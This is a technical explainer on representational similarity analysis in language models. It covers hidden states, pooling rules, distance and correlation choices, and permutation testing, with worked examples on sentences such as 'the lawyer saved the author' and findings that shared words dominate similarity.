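# Representational similarity analysis in language models: telling shared words from shared roles and shared meaning

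## Layers, activation vectors and the ways two sentences can be alike

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for studying what a system represents by measuring how similar its internal responses are to one another. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed it for brain imaging in 2008. Researchers have since applied it to language models, the neural networks behind systems that generate text, in papers such as *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2024). A language model's internal responses are activation vectors, which are long lists of numbers the model computes while producing its output.

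When a language model produces similar vectors for two sentences, it represents them as alike in some respect, but the similarity score doesn't show which one. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" use the same words in the same construction but describe opposite events. A high score for this pair could come from the shared words or the shared grammar, and it would be some evidence that the vectors don't record who saved whom. Most of the work on RSA in language models that concerns words, roles and meaning tries to distinguish such explanations.

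### From tokens to hidden states

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into several. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token despite its length, but "bestest" is split into parts. Words like "lawyer", "saved" and "author" are common enough to be one token each in most vocabularies.

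Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a starting vector, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. BERT and GPT-2 Small, two older models still common in experiments, have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A five-token sentence therefore has 160 hidden states in that model, and a researcher comparing two sentences must choose which to use.

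Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head weights the tokens available to it by how well a vector derived from the current token matches vectors derived from the others. It then adds a weighted sum of transformed versions of those tokens' hidden states to the current token's state. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a useful head would give "chicken" a large weight at the token "it". In "the lawyer saved the author", a head could bring information about "lawyer" into the state for "saved". GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in every layer, working in parallel. The feed-forward network transforms each token's state separately.

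What matters most for similarity is that both components add to the existing state and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name "residual stream" for the running sum that results. In a notation slightly simpler than the one that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l* is

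$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads at that token and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward network. Unrolling this down to the embedding $h_i^{0}$ gives

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( a_i^{k} + f_i^{k} \right)$$

So the word's embedding is still a term in the sum at the last layer. Two sentences that both contain "lawyer" share that term, whatever the layers have added.

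The equation does not show how much the embedding still contributes by then. Later additions may be far larger than the embedding, and they may also cancel it. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons remove earlier information by writing its negative back into the stream. Transformers also rescale their vectors at regular points to keep training stable. Ferrando and colleagues note that early designs did this at the output of each block, while modern ones do it at the input. In the early designs, including BERT, the running sum is rescaled at every step, so the plain addition above is only an approximation.

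Models also differ in which tokens each hidden state can draw on, and this affects sentence comparison. BERT is bidirectional, so its heads can use tokens to the left and to the right. GPT-2, Llama 2 and most models that generate text are left-to-right (or "causal"), and the state for each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a left-to-right model reaches "lawyer" in "the lawyer saved the author", the verb has not yet appeared in the input, so the hidden state there cannot encode that the lawyer did the saving.

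### Turning a sentence into one vector

A sentence leaves behind one hidden state per token at every layer, and comparing sentences of different lengths calls for a single vector. The rule that produces it is the pooling rule. Two rules dominate. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all *n* tokens at a layer, and last-token pooling keeps only the final one:

$$\bar{h}_{\text{mean}}^{l} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{l} \qquad\qquad \bar{h}_{\text{last}}^{l} = h_n^{l}$$

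Averages ignore order. Before the first layer, "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer" have exactly the same mean vector, because both average the same five embeddings. This is true even in models that add a vector for each position to the embeddings, since both sentences have the same five positions. Any difference between the means in later layers has to come from what the layers add.

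Mean pooling has a further problem in left-to-right models. "The author saved the lawyer" and "the author was saved by the lawyer" both open with "the author", and the hidden states for those two tokens are identical at every layer, even though the author is the rescuer in one sentence and is rescued in the other. The average mixes these uninformative states with the later ones. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) makes the more general point that a mean treats every token equally and so dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. Information about who did what may well be such a signal.

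Last-token pooling avoids the dilution, because the final token is the only one in a left-to-right model whose state can depend on the whole sentence. But the model is trained to predict the next token, and *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that this objective does not require the last state to summarise the sentence. *Causal2Vec* (2025) also cites evidence that the final state depends heavily on tokens near the end, which is mainly a problem for long texts. In short sentences, the more obvious problem is that the two sentences being compared may end in different words. "The lawyer saved the author" ends in "author" and "The author saved the lawyer" ends in "lawyer", so their final states start from different embeddings for a reason that has little to do with roles.

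Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, avoided this by using the state of the closing full stop, which is the same token in every sentence. For BERT, they used the special marker at the start of each input. They also repeated the analysis with mean pooling and found no qualitative difference, but this may not hold for other sentences.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) has the broadest comparison of pooling rules, covering 19 of them (one turned out to duplicate the mean) on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tests whether a simple classifier can detect a trait, such as an academic tone, from a passage's pooled vector. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage with the trait above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. The best rule, which pools over windows of text, averaged 0.780, and last-token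 pooling averaged 0.764. On traits of middling difficulty the gap was wider, between 0.042 and 0.113. These results are a good reason to check more than one rule, but they don't show which to use on a five-word sentence, because most of the passages ran to 300 tokens or more and classification is a different task from measuring similarity.

### Who did what: agent, patient and thematic relation

A thematic role is the part a participant plays in an event. The agent is the doer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2023) define in *Semantic Role Labeling* as "the volitional causer of an event". The patient is the one acted on. (Their chapter mostly calls the participant most directly affected the "theme" and uses "proto-patient" for a broader category.) In "the lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent and the author is the patient.

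Roles differ from grammatical functions, but the two are easy to confuse because the agent of an English sentence is so often its subject. In the passive sentence "the author was saved by the lawyer", the subject is the author, who is the patient. The subject of an active sentence can also be the thing affected, as in "the window broke", which has no agent.

Linguists have not agreed on a complete list of roles, and even "agent" is hard to define exactly. Most agents are animate, act on purpose and cause something to happen, but some lack one or more of these properties. This is hardly a problem for sentences about lawyers rescuing authors, which is one reason to use them in experiments.

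Phrases without a verb can also differ in how their parts relate. A brick house is made of brick, while a country house is located in the country, though neither phrase contains a word for that relation. This unstated link between the two nouns of a compound is called its thematic relation. Researchers can use it to test whether similarity between very short inputs reflects shared words or shared meaning. In the materials that Ormerod and colleagues used, "mountain cabin" shares a word with "mountain magazine" but shares its relation, "located in", with "kitchen breeze".

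### Four kinds of likeness

Two sentences can have the same words, the same grammar, the same thematic roles or the same overall meaning. We say they have the same roles when the same participants fill them. For example, the lawyer is the agent in both sentences, even if they use different words for the lawyer. Four sentences from the materials of Denning and colleagues show how two sentences can be alike in some of these ways but not others.

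| Pair | Words | Grammar | Roles | Overall meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the lawyer saved the author" / "the author saved the lawyer" | same | same | reversed | different |
| "the lawyer saved the author" / "the author was saved by the lawyer" | same, except "was" and "by" | different | same | same |
| "the lawyer saved the author" / "the attorney rescued the writer" | only "the" | same | same | nearly the same |
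| "the author saved the lawyer" / "the author was saved by the lawyer" | same, except "was" and "by" | different | reversed | different |
| "the author saved the lawyer" / "the attorney rescued the writer" | only "the" | same | reversed | different |
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" / "the attorney rescued the writer" | only "the" | different | same | nearly the same |

The most misleading pair is "the author saved the lawyer" and "the author was saved by the lawyer". Both sentences have the same subject and the same noun order, and only "was" and "by" show that the roles are reversed. "Grammar" in the table refers to whether the construction is active or passive, so these two sentences differ in grammar. But a similarity score could just as well reflect word order or the choice of subject, which would make them look more alike.

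The columns for roles and meaning agree in every row, so we can't use these four sentences to distinguish a vector that tracks roles from one that tracks meaning in general. To separate the two, we need to change the verb. "The lawyer sued the author" has the same agent and patient as "the lawyer saved the author", but a different meaning.

Denning and colleagues started from 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" and wrote variants of each using hand-set rules that swap the nouns, make the sentence passive, or substitute near-synonyms. The events are reversible, in that a lawyer could save an author about as easily as an author could save a lawyer. A model therefore can't get the roles right from the nouns alone, as it could in "the ball was kicked by the boy", where only the boy could plausibly be the kicker.

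Ordinary text is full of such shortcuts. In a sentence about a boy, a ball and a kick, the boy is almost always the one kicking. Two reports of the same rescue will tend to repeat the same names and verbs and to put the rescuer first, so all four kinds of likeness rise and fall together. Denning and colleagues make a narrower version of this point: earlier studies that found role information in language models often relied on natural text, which probably contains few hard cases.

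This matters because researchers draw conclusions about meaning from similarity scores. Ormerod and colleagues, for instance, conclude that transformers "meaningfully encode implicit relational semantic knowledge" about compounds. To support the claim, they used matched groups of compounds in which shared words and shared relations varied separately. A collection of everyday sentences has no such matching, so vector similarity could rise with similarity of meaning even if the model's vectors recorded little more than which words were present.

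## How representational similarity analysis is computed at each layer

Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of distances between the same items. The first set contains the distance between the model's vectors for each pair of items. The second usually expresses a researcher's hypothesis, such as "sentences with the same roles should be close together". The result is the correlation between the two sets, which the researcher computes separately for each layer.

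### From sentences to a table of distances

The researcher first chooses *n* items, which can be words, phrases or sentences. RSA can only pick up differences that the items contain, so a set made up entirely of active sentences can't show whether a model distinguishes active from passive. The researcher then runs each item through the model, takes the hidden states after layer *l*, and pools them into one vector per item, $x_i^l$. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of similarity measures for neural networks, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) stack such vectors into a matrix with one row per item and one column per unit (a position in the vector).

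Next come the distances between the vectors. Two common choices are cosine distance and correlation distance. Leaving out the layer index, these are

$$d_{\cos}(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

$$d_{\text{corr}}(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot (x_j - \bar{x}_j)}{\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j - \bar{x}_j \rVert}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of the numbers in $x_i$. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The fraction in the second formula is the Pearson correlation between the two vectors, so correlation distance is 1 minus Pearson. It differs from cosine distance only in subtracting each vector's own average first, and the two nearly coincide when those averages are close to zero. Ormerod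 and colleagues give 1 minus Pearson in their general description of RSA and then use cosine in their first experiment.

Both measures ignore vector length. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that, as a result, two weak responses in brain data can be close in Euclidean distance but have a large correlation distance.

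The distances for all pairs go into an *n* × *n* table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The distance between two items is the same in both directions, and every item is at distance 0 from itself, so researchers keep only the part above the diagonal, the upper triangle, which has $n(n-1)/2$ entries. Four sentences give 6 distances, and 5,000 nouns give about 12.5 million. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied that many nouns in *From Associations to Activations* and sampled 500,000 of the pairs for their correlations.

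Tables of distances let researchers compare models without matching up the individual numbers in their hidden states. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Nobody knows which of the 768 numbers in a BERT hidden state, if any, corresponds to a given one of the 4,096 in a Llama 2 hidden state, so comparing the vectors directly would require a mapping between them. But the tables computed from the two models are the same size if the sentences are the same. Researchers can also build such a table from human similarity ratings or a theory of grammar.

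### Writing down a hypothesis

A hypothesis RDM is a table of the distances we would expect if one property alone governed similarity. In the simplest kind, pairs that share the property get 0 and all other pairs get 1. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, built one for parts of speech, with 0 for two nouns or two verbs and 1 for a noun and a verb. The entries can also be graded. Another of their tables combined parts of speech with a dictionary's tags for each word. Two words got 0 if they shared both, 0.25 if they shared only the part of speech and 0.5 if they shared only a tag. (Neuroscientists usually call these tables "model RDMs", which is confusing when the thing under study is itself a model.)

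If $D^l$ is the model's RDM at layer *l* and $H$ is the hypothesis RDM, the RSA score is the correlation between their upper triangles:

$$r^l = \text{corr}\left( \{D_{ij}^l\}_{i<j}, \; \{H_{ij}\}_{i<j} \right)$$

This is a second-order comparison, because it correlates distances and not the vectors themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to know whether words or roles govern similarity at some layer, and we have four sentences:

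1. "the lawyer saved the author"
2. "the author saved the lawyer"
3. "the attorney rescued the writer"
4. "the writer rescued the attorney"

Sentences 1 and 3 describe the same event in different words, and so do sentences 2 and 4. Sentences 1 and 2 use the same words with the roles reversed, as do sentences 3 and 4. The model distances in this table are invented. The word RDM excludes "the", which appears in all four sentences.

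| Pair | Model distance | Word RDM | Role RDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

To get the Pearson correlation between two columns, we subtract each column's mean from its entries, multiply the results row by row and add the products. The mean is 0.30 for the model distances and 2/3 for each hypothesis column. The products sum to 0.50 for words and −0.20 for roles. We then divide each sum by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations, which is $\sqrt{0.19 \times 1.333} \approx 0.503$ in both cases. The model's RDM therefore correlates at 0.99 with the word RDM and at −0.40 with the role RDM.

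This layer does contain some information about roles. Among the pairs that share no words, the dissimilarity is 0.40 for those with the same roles and 0.45 for those with reversed roles, so sentences with the same roles are slightly more alike, as expected.

The score is negative because of the choice of sentences. Every pair that shares its words also has reversed roles, so the two hypothesis RDMs correlate at −0.50. A model whose distances depended only on words would score 1 with the word RDM and −0.50 with the role RDM. The baseline for no role information in this set of sentences is therefore −0.50 rather than 0, and −0.40 is slightly above it. Partial correlation can correct for this by removing the part of both the model's distances and the role RDM that the word RDM predicts.

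The size of an RSA score is also hard to interpret because vectors can record many things at once. Papadimitriou and Prince did not expect high correlations with any of their simple grammatical hypotheses, since a high correlation would mean that the vectors recorded little besides, say, part of speech. They suggest comparing scores across hypotheses or stages of training. To show what score a meaningless grouping would get, they also included a control table in which words were randomly sorted into classes of the same sizes as a real set of verb classes.

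### Comparing pairs directly

Researchers also use the name RSA more loosely, for studies that skip the hypothesis RDM and compare the similarities of particular pairs. In the example, such a study would compare the average distance within role-reversed pairs that share words (0.05) with the average within same-role pairs that use different words (0.40). This is a first-order comparison because it uses the distances themselves.

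Comparing the distances directly shows the size of each effect. Among the pairs with reversed roles, the distance is 0.05 when the words are the same and 0.45 when they differ, so words make a difference of 0.40. Among the pairs with different words, the distance is 0.40 when the roles are the same and 0.45 when they are reversed, so roles make a difference of only 0.05. The RSA correlation doesn't show these sizes, because it stays the same when all distances are multiplied by the same factor. If every distance in the example were ten times smaller, the scores would still be 0.99 and −0.40. But the correlation uses every pair at once, and it works with any second table, even one on a different scale, such as human ratings.

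Before comparing results across studies, it helps to check which method each one used. For example, the same layer of the same model could give a similarity of 0.95 between role-reversed sentences and a correlation of −0.40 with the role RDM.

### One score for every layer

Repeating the calculation at each layer with the same items and hypothesis RDM gives a curve of scores across the depth of the model. If similarity at some later layer depended only on roles, the scores there would be 1 with roles and −0.50 with words. A layer where similarity depended only on words would show the reverse. More realistic curves rise and fall much less.

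Researchers differ on whether to include the embeddings, often called layer 0. Schiekiera and colleagues left them out because embeddings carry no context and tend to reflect word identity. That is a good reason to include them as a baseline in a study of how much shared words contribute.

Computing a score at each of 32 layers also makes it more likely that one will be high by chance. If a researcher reports only the highest score, it is likely to be somewhat inflated by chance, and a significance test has to account for the fact that it was picked from 32.

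### Which vectors go in

Pooling comes before the distance computation and can affect its results. With mean pooling, sentences 1 and 2 have identical vectors at layer 0, so their distance there is 0.

Last-token pooling can make it hard to tell shared roles from shared word meanings in these four sentences. The pairs with the same roles are also the pairs that end in near-synonyms, with "author" and "writer" ending sentences 1 and 3, and "lawyer" and "attorney" ending sentences 2 and 4. Their final states could be similar simply because the final words have similar meanings, which would raise the score with the role RDM even if the model had no record of who saved whom. Using the state of a closing full stop reduces this problem, although that state can still draw heavily on the word just before it.

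In their study of compounds, Ormerod and colleagues compared three token spans: the first noun, the second noun, and the whole compound. In the models trained only on English, either the second noun or the whole compound best matched the hypothesis RDM.

The text around an item also affects the result. Schiekiera and colleagues had eight models repeatedly pick the two words most related to a cue from 16 candidates, then measured how closely each model's hidden states matched its choices. The match peaked about 30% of the way through the network when they took each noun's state from a short prompt, such as a question about the word's meaning, and about 72% of the way through when they averaged the noun's states over 50 sentences from the web. The models, nouns and task were the same in both cases. A claim that some kind of meaning "emerges" at a certain layer may therefore depend on how the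 researchers extracted the vectors.

### Narrow cones and oversized units

Cosine distance works best when vectors spread out in all directions. Schiekiera and colleagues, citing Ethayarajh (2019), note that hidden states often lie in a narrow cone instead, so even unrelated items have high cosine similarity. This is called anisotropy.

A large component shared by all the vectors can make their cosine similarities high even when the rest of their content differs. Subtracting the mean vector removes this component. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 because they share a large first unit. After we subtract their mean, (10, 0, 0), the similarities become 0, −0.71 and −0.71.

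This is most damaging to direct comparisons, where a similarity of 0.95 sounds high but may be ordinary for that layer. RSA is partly protected, because adding the same amount to every distance leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The protection isn't complete. Write two vectors as $m + a$ and $m + b$, where $m$ is the shared part and $a$ and $b$ are much shorter and at right angles to it. Their cosine distance is then approximately

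$$1 - \cos(m + a, \, m + b) \approx \frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2 \lVert m \rVert^2}$$

This is a squared Euclidean distance, scaled down. Cosine is supposed to ignore length, but an item will be far from almost all the others if the part of its vector that it doesn't share with them is long.

The usual remedy is mean-centring, which subtracts from each unit its average over all items. Correlation distance also subtracts a mean, but it is each vector's mean over its own units, and subtracting it would not remove a direction that all items share. Schiekiera and colleagues centred their vectors separately for every model, layer and extraction method, and had 5,000 words to average over. With only a handful of items, centring itself creates differences, because the centred vectors must sum to zero and so partly point away from each other. This accounts for some of the −0.71 in the invented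 case. For a small set of sentences, it is safer to estimate the mean from a larger sample of similar text.

Centring does not correct for units that vary far more than the others. A unit's contribution to the average squared distance is proportional to its variance. In a hidden state with 4,096 units, a single unit with 100 times the standard deviation of the rest would contribute 10,000 times as much as any other unit, more than the other 4,095 combined. The RDM would then mostly reflect that one unit. Papadimitriou and Prince cite a finding by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) that oversized units can distort distances while having little influence on what the model does.

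Per-unit standardisation deals with both problems. For unit *k* of item *i*,

$$z_{ik} = \frac{x_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the items. The researcher then computes distances from the *z* values, in which every unit has the same variance. Brain researchers do something similar when they divide the signal from each small volume of tissue, or voxel, by its noise, as van den Bosch and colleagues recommend. The analogy is loose, though. A brain scan differs each time a person sees the same picture, and that variation provides an estimate of the noise. A language model normally gives the same hidden states each time it processes the same sentence, so all the variation in a unit comes from differences between the sentences. A unit may have a high variance because it carries something important, and standardisation reduces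 its influence all the same. It also magnifies units that barely vary at all.

Another option is to rank the units within each vector by value and correlate the ranks, which Papadimitriou and Prince call Spearman distance. An enormous value then counts only as the highest rank. They got nearly identical results when they repeated their experiments on word meaning with cosine and Euclidean distance. However, they studied vocabulary embeddings, and hidden states in later layers may be more sensitive to the choice of distance.

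### Pearson, Spearman or Kendall

The choice of correlation between the two RDMs is separate from the choice of distance between vectors, even though Pearson and Spearman are options for both. When comparing RDMs, Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the distances, while Spearman correlation replaces them with ranks and measures only whether larger distances in one RDM go with larger distances in the other.

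In the four-sentence example, the correlation with words is 0.87 using Spearman and 0.99 using Pearson, while the correlation with roles is 0.00 using Spearman and −0.40 using Pearson. Ranking makes the step from 0.05 to 0.40 equal to the step from 0.40 to 0.45, so the small effect of roles counts for much more under Spearman. Someone who looked only at the role scores for these six distances could report a clear negative relation with Pearson and none with Spearman.

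Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for brain data because researchers can't assume that a scanner's signal rises in proportion to the activity behind it. This argument is weaker for language models, where researchers have the exact vectors. But there is no particular reason to think a cosine distance of 0.40 means "eight times as different" as 0.05, so the case for Pearson correlation isn't decisive either. Reporting both kinds of correlation takes little extra work.

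Spearman's rank correlation can favour hypothesis RDMs made of 0s and 1s because they contain many ties. For these RDMs, Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's tau-a, which is the number of pairs of entries that have the same order in both RDMs, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In a simulation where the true pattern was known, tau-a ranked it first, but Spearman ranked two cruder patterns, which sorted the items into categories, significantly higher. Spearman might similarly favour a 0-or-1 role RDM over a word RDM that records the exact proportion of shared words, simply because the role RDM's predictions are less detailed.

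Tau-a has a drawback too, because ties lower the highest score it can reach. The example has 15 pairs of entries, 7 of which are tied in the word RDM. The other 8 have the same order in both tables, so the tau-a with words is 8/15, or 0.53, which is the highest score possible with these ties. The tau-a with roles is 0.

### Testing significance by permuting items

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that the data points are independent. The entries of an RDM aren't, because each item contributes to many of them. With 100 sentences, each one appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so a single unusual vector would shift 99 distances, and the test would treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

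A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the item labels of one RDM, which reorders its rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation. Repeating this many times shows what correlations would occur if the two RDMs were unrelated. For example, the neuroscience paper *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* shuffled the labels 1,000 times and required the real correlation to exceed 95% of the shuffled ones.

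In the four-sentence example, the two tests give very different p-values for the correlation of 0.99 with words. If we treat the six distances as independent, the p-value is below 0.0001. But there are only 24 ways to order four sentences, and 8 of them leave the word RDM unchanged because they keep the same sentences paired up. Another 8 give a correlation of −0.40, and the last 8 give −0.60. A third of all shuffles therefore give a correlation of 0.99, so the p-value is 0.33. The example illustrates the method, but four sentences are too few to provide evidence about a model.

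Nili and colleagues put the absolute minimum at 7 items, and their software requires at least 20. More may be needed when the items are closely matched, because many shuffles then produce the same table. To correct for searching over layers, the researcher can record the highest score across layers for each shuffle and compare the highest score from the unshuffled data with those.

The permutation test shows only whether a hypothesis is related to the model's distances. It can't show that words matter more than roles, because it simulates a situation where neither matters. To compare two hypotheses, Nili and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and checking how consistently one hypothesis fits the model's distances better than the other. They warn that the basic version of this test is slightly optimistic.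 Ormerod and colleagues handled the dependence differently. Their compounds came in 60 groups of five, so they calculated a correlation for each group and used the 60 results as the data points when they compared conditions.

### From brain imaging to language models

Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote the founding paper, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. They faced the same problem described above for BERT and Llama 2, because researchers could not say which part of a model corresponded to which voxel or neuron. The idea of comparing networks through their internal distances is older, and Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, trace it to Laakso and Cottrell (2000).

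Layer-by-layer RSA appeared in vision research before it spread to language research. In 2016, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images to compute a separate RDM for each layer of an image-recognition network, then compared these with RDMs from brain recordings.

Abnar and colleagues applied RSA to several language models and to the brain activity of people reading a story. They used cosine similarity within each model and Pearson correlation between models. When they compared the first and last layers of the same network, the correlation was about 0.35 for BERT, but about 0.75 and 0.80 for two recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. BERT has more layers than either, which explains part of the difference. In the same year, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used RSA to compare networks' vectors for sentences with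 the sentences' syntax trees. Lepori and McCoy (2020) used hypothesis RDMs to test whether BERT's vectors reflect grammatical dependencies, such as the link between a verb and its subject.

Papadimitriou and Prince apply the hypothesis-driven approach to stages of training as well as layers. They computed RDMs for the vocabulary embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, at 339 points during training. Correlations with human ratings of word similarity nearly reached their final level within the first 10,000 training steps, and correlations with grammatical categories peaked after about 15% of training. The embeddings kept changing after that. The words that moved most were rare and often technical, and they moved closer to their own inflected forms.

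## How shared words raise similarity, from the first layer to the last

Sentences that share words have similar vectors even before the first layer of a transformer. We can calculate the size of this effect with simple arithmetic on the embeddings, which gives a baseline for how similar the vectors would be if they depended only on which words were present. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect through the full depth of several models, and both found that it weakened with depth but did not disappear.

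### What the embeddings alone predict

Suppose two sentences each have *n* different words, and *k* of those words appear in both. Suppose also that every word's embedding has length 1 and is at right angles to every other word's embedding. Mean pooling gives sentence *A* the vector

$$x_A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{w \in A} e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of word *w*. In the dot product of two such vectors, each shared word contributes $1/n^2$ and every pair of different words contributes 0, so the total is $k/n^2$. By the same reasoning, the squared length of each vector is $n/n^2$, or $1/n$. The cosine similarity is therefore

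$$\cos(x_A, x_B) = \frac{k/n^2}{1/n} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Two ten-word sentences with seven words in common score 0.7, whatever they mean. For sentences of lengths *m* and *n* with *k* words in common, the score is $k/\sqrt{mn}$.

Repeated words count for more, because their embeddings enter the sum more than once. "The" occurs twice in "the lawyer saved the author", which gives these similarities to other sentences:

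| Compared with "the lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Cosine from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| "the author saved the lawyer" | reversed | 1.00 |
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" | same | 0.88 |
| "the lawyer sued the author" | same, but a different event | 0.86 |
| "the attorney rescued the writer" | same | 0.57 |

The sentence with reversed roles gets the highest score. The paraphrase in new words gets the lowest, 0.57, which comes entirely from the word "the".

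Real embeddings are not at right angles to one another. "Lawyer" and "attorney" have similar embeddings, and if each of the three pairs of near-synonyms had a cosine of 0.5, the paraphrase would score 0.79. That would still be the lowest score in the table. Embeddings can also lie in a narrow cone, so that any two different words have some cosine *c* above 0. For sentences without repeated words, the formula then becomes

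$$\cos(x_A, x_B) = \frac{k + (n^2 - k)\,c}{n + n(n-1)\,c}$$

With five words, two of them shared, and *c* = 0.2, the similarity is 0.73 instead of 0.40. Each further shared word adds 0.09 instead of 0.20. The cone raises scores and narrows the differences between them, but more shared words still mean a higher score.

For a role-reversed pair, the similarity is 1 whatever the embeddings are, except for a small difference in BERT. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding and then rescales the result before the first layer. The rescaling differs slightly between "lawyer" in second place and "lawyer" in fifth, so the two means are not exactly equal. GPT-2 adds position vectors without that rescaling, and Llama 2 adds none because it handles position in its attention heads.

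The state of a closing full stop starts out the same in every sentence, so before the first layer all pairs have a cosine of 1 (or nearly 1 if the model has position vectors and the sentences differ in length). Shared words have no effect on similarity at this point, since the full stop gets all its information about the words through attention.

The first information to arrive is still mostly about words. In the first layer, an attention head adds to the full stop's state a sum of the form

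$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j V e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token *j*, *V* is the head's own transformation and $\alpha_j$ is the weight it gives that token. If the weights depended only on the words, this sum would be the same for "the lawyer saved the author" and "the author saved the lawyer". A head can create a difference at this stage only if its weights also depend on position. From the second layer on, heads can draw on states that already differ, such as a state for "author" that contains information about the verb before it. So a record of which words occurred can reach the full stop in one step, while a record of who saved whom needs either position or an intermediate step.

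### Why word identity lasts

The hidden state is the word's embedding plus everything the layers have added. The shared embedding alone would not keep similarity high as the additions grew. If the embedding has length 1, and the layers' total addition in each of two sentences has length *r* and is orthogonal to the embedding and to the other addition, then the same word in those two sentences has a cosine similarity of $1/(1+r^2)$. This is 0.5 when the additions are as long as the embedding and 0.1 when they are three times as long.

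But the additions also depend on the word. The feed-forward network in the first layer receives a state that is still largely the embedding of "lawyer", so it will tend to add a similar vector wherever "lawyer" occurs. The next layer receives that addition along with the embedding. Information about the word can therefore persist even if later additions are much larger than the original embedding.

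Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, provide some evidence about where a model keeps this information. They trained probes, which are small classifiers or regressions, to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", from the model's internal activations. In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on hidden states but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of attention heads. This is consistent with the running sum carrying the word forward while the heads mostly add context.

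### One word with two meanings

A direct way to compare the influence of words and meaning is to vary them separately. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did this with words that have more than one sense, such as "bank". Their pairs of sentences fell into four conditions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
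| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which annotators marked the dictionary sense of words. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses, and found usable synonyms for 251 of them. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, BERT, three Pythia models and two Llama 2 models. At every layer, they computed cosine similarities between activations inside the feed-forward network at the target word.

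These activations are the intermediate values from which the feed-forward network computes what it adds to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself. Attention outputs showed the same pattern, and the paper cites earlier work by Ethayarajh (2019) in which hidden states clustered by word before they clustered by sense.

Pairs with the same word and the same meaning were the most similar, followed by pairs with the same word but different meanings, then synonyms, then unrelated pairs. This is lexical dominance, the finding that shared words account for more of the similarity between activation vectors than shared roles or meaning do. Lexical dominance held in all nine models. In Llama 2 70B, similarity averaged over all layers was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

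To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa defined a lexical contribution ratio. With *M* for the mean similarity in each condition, it is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

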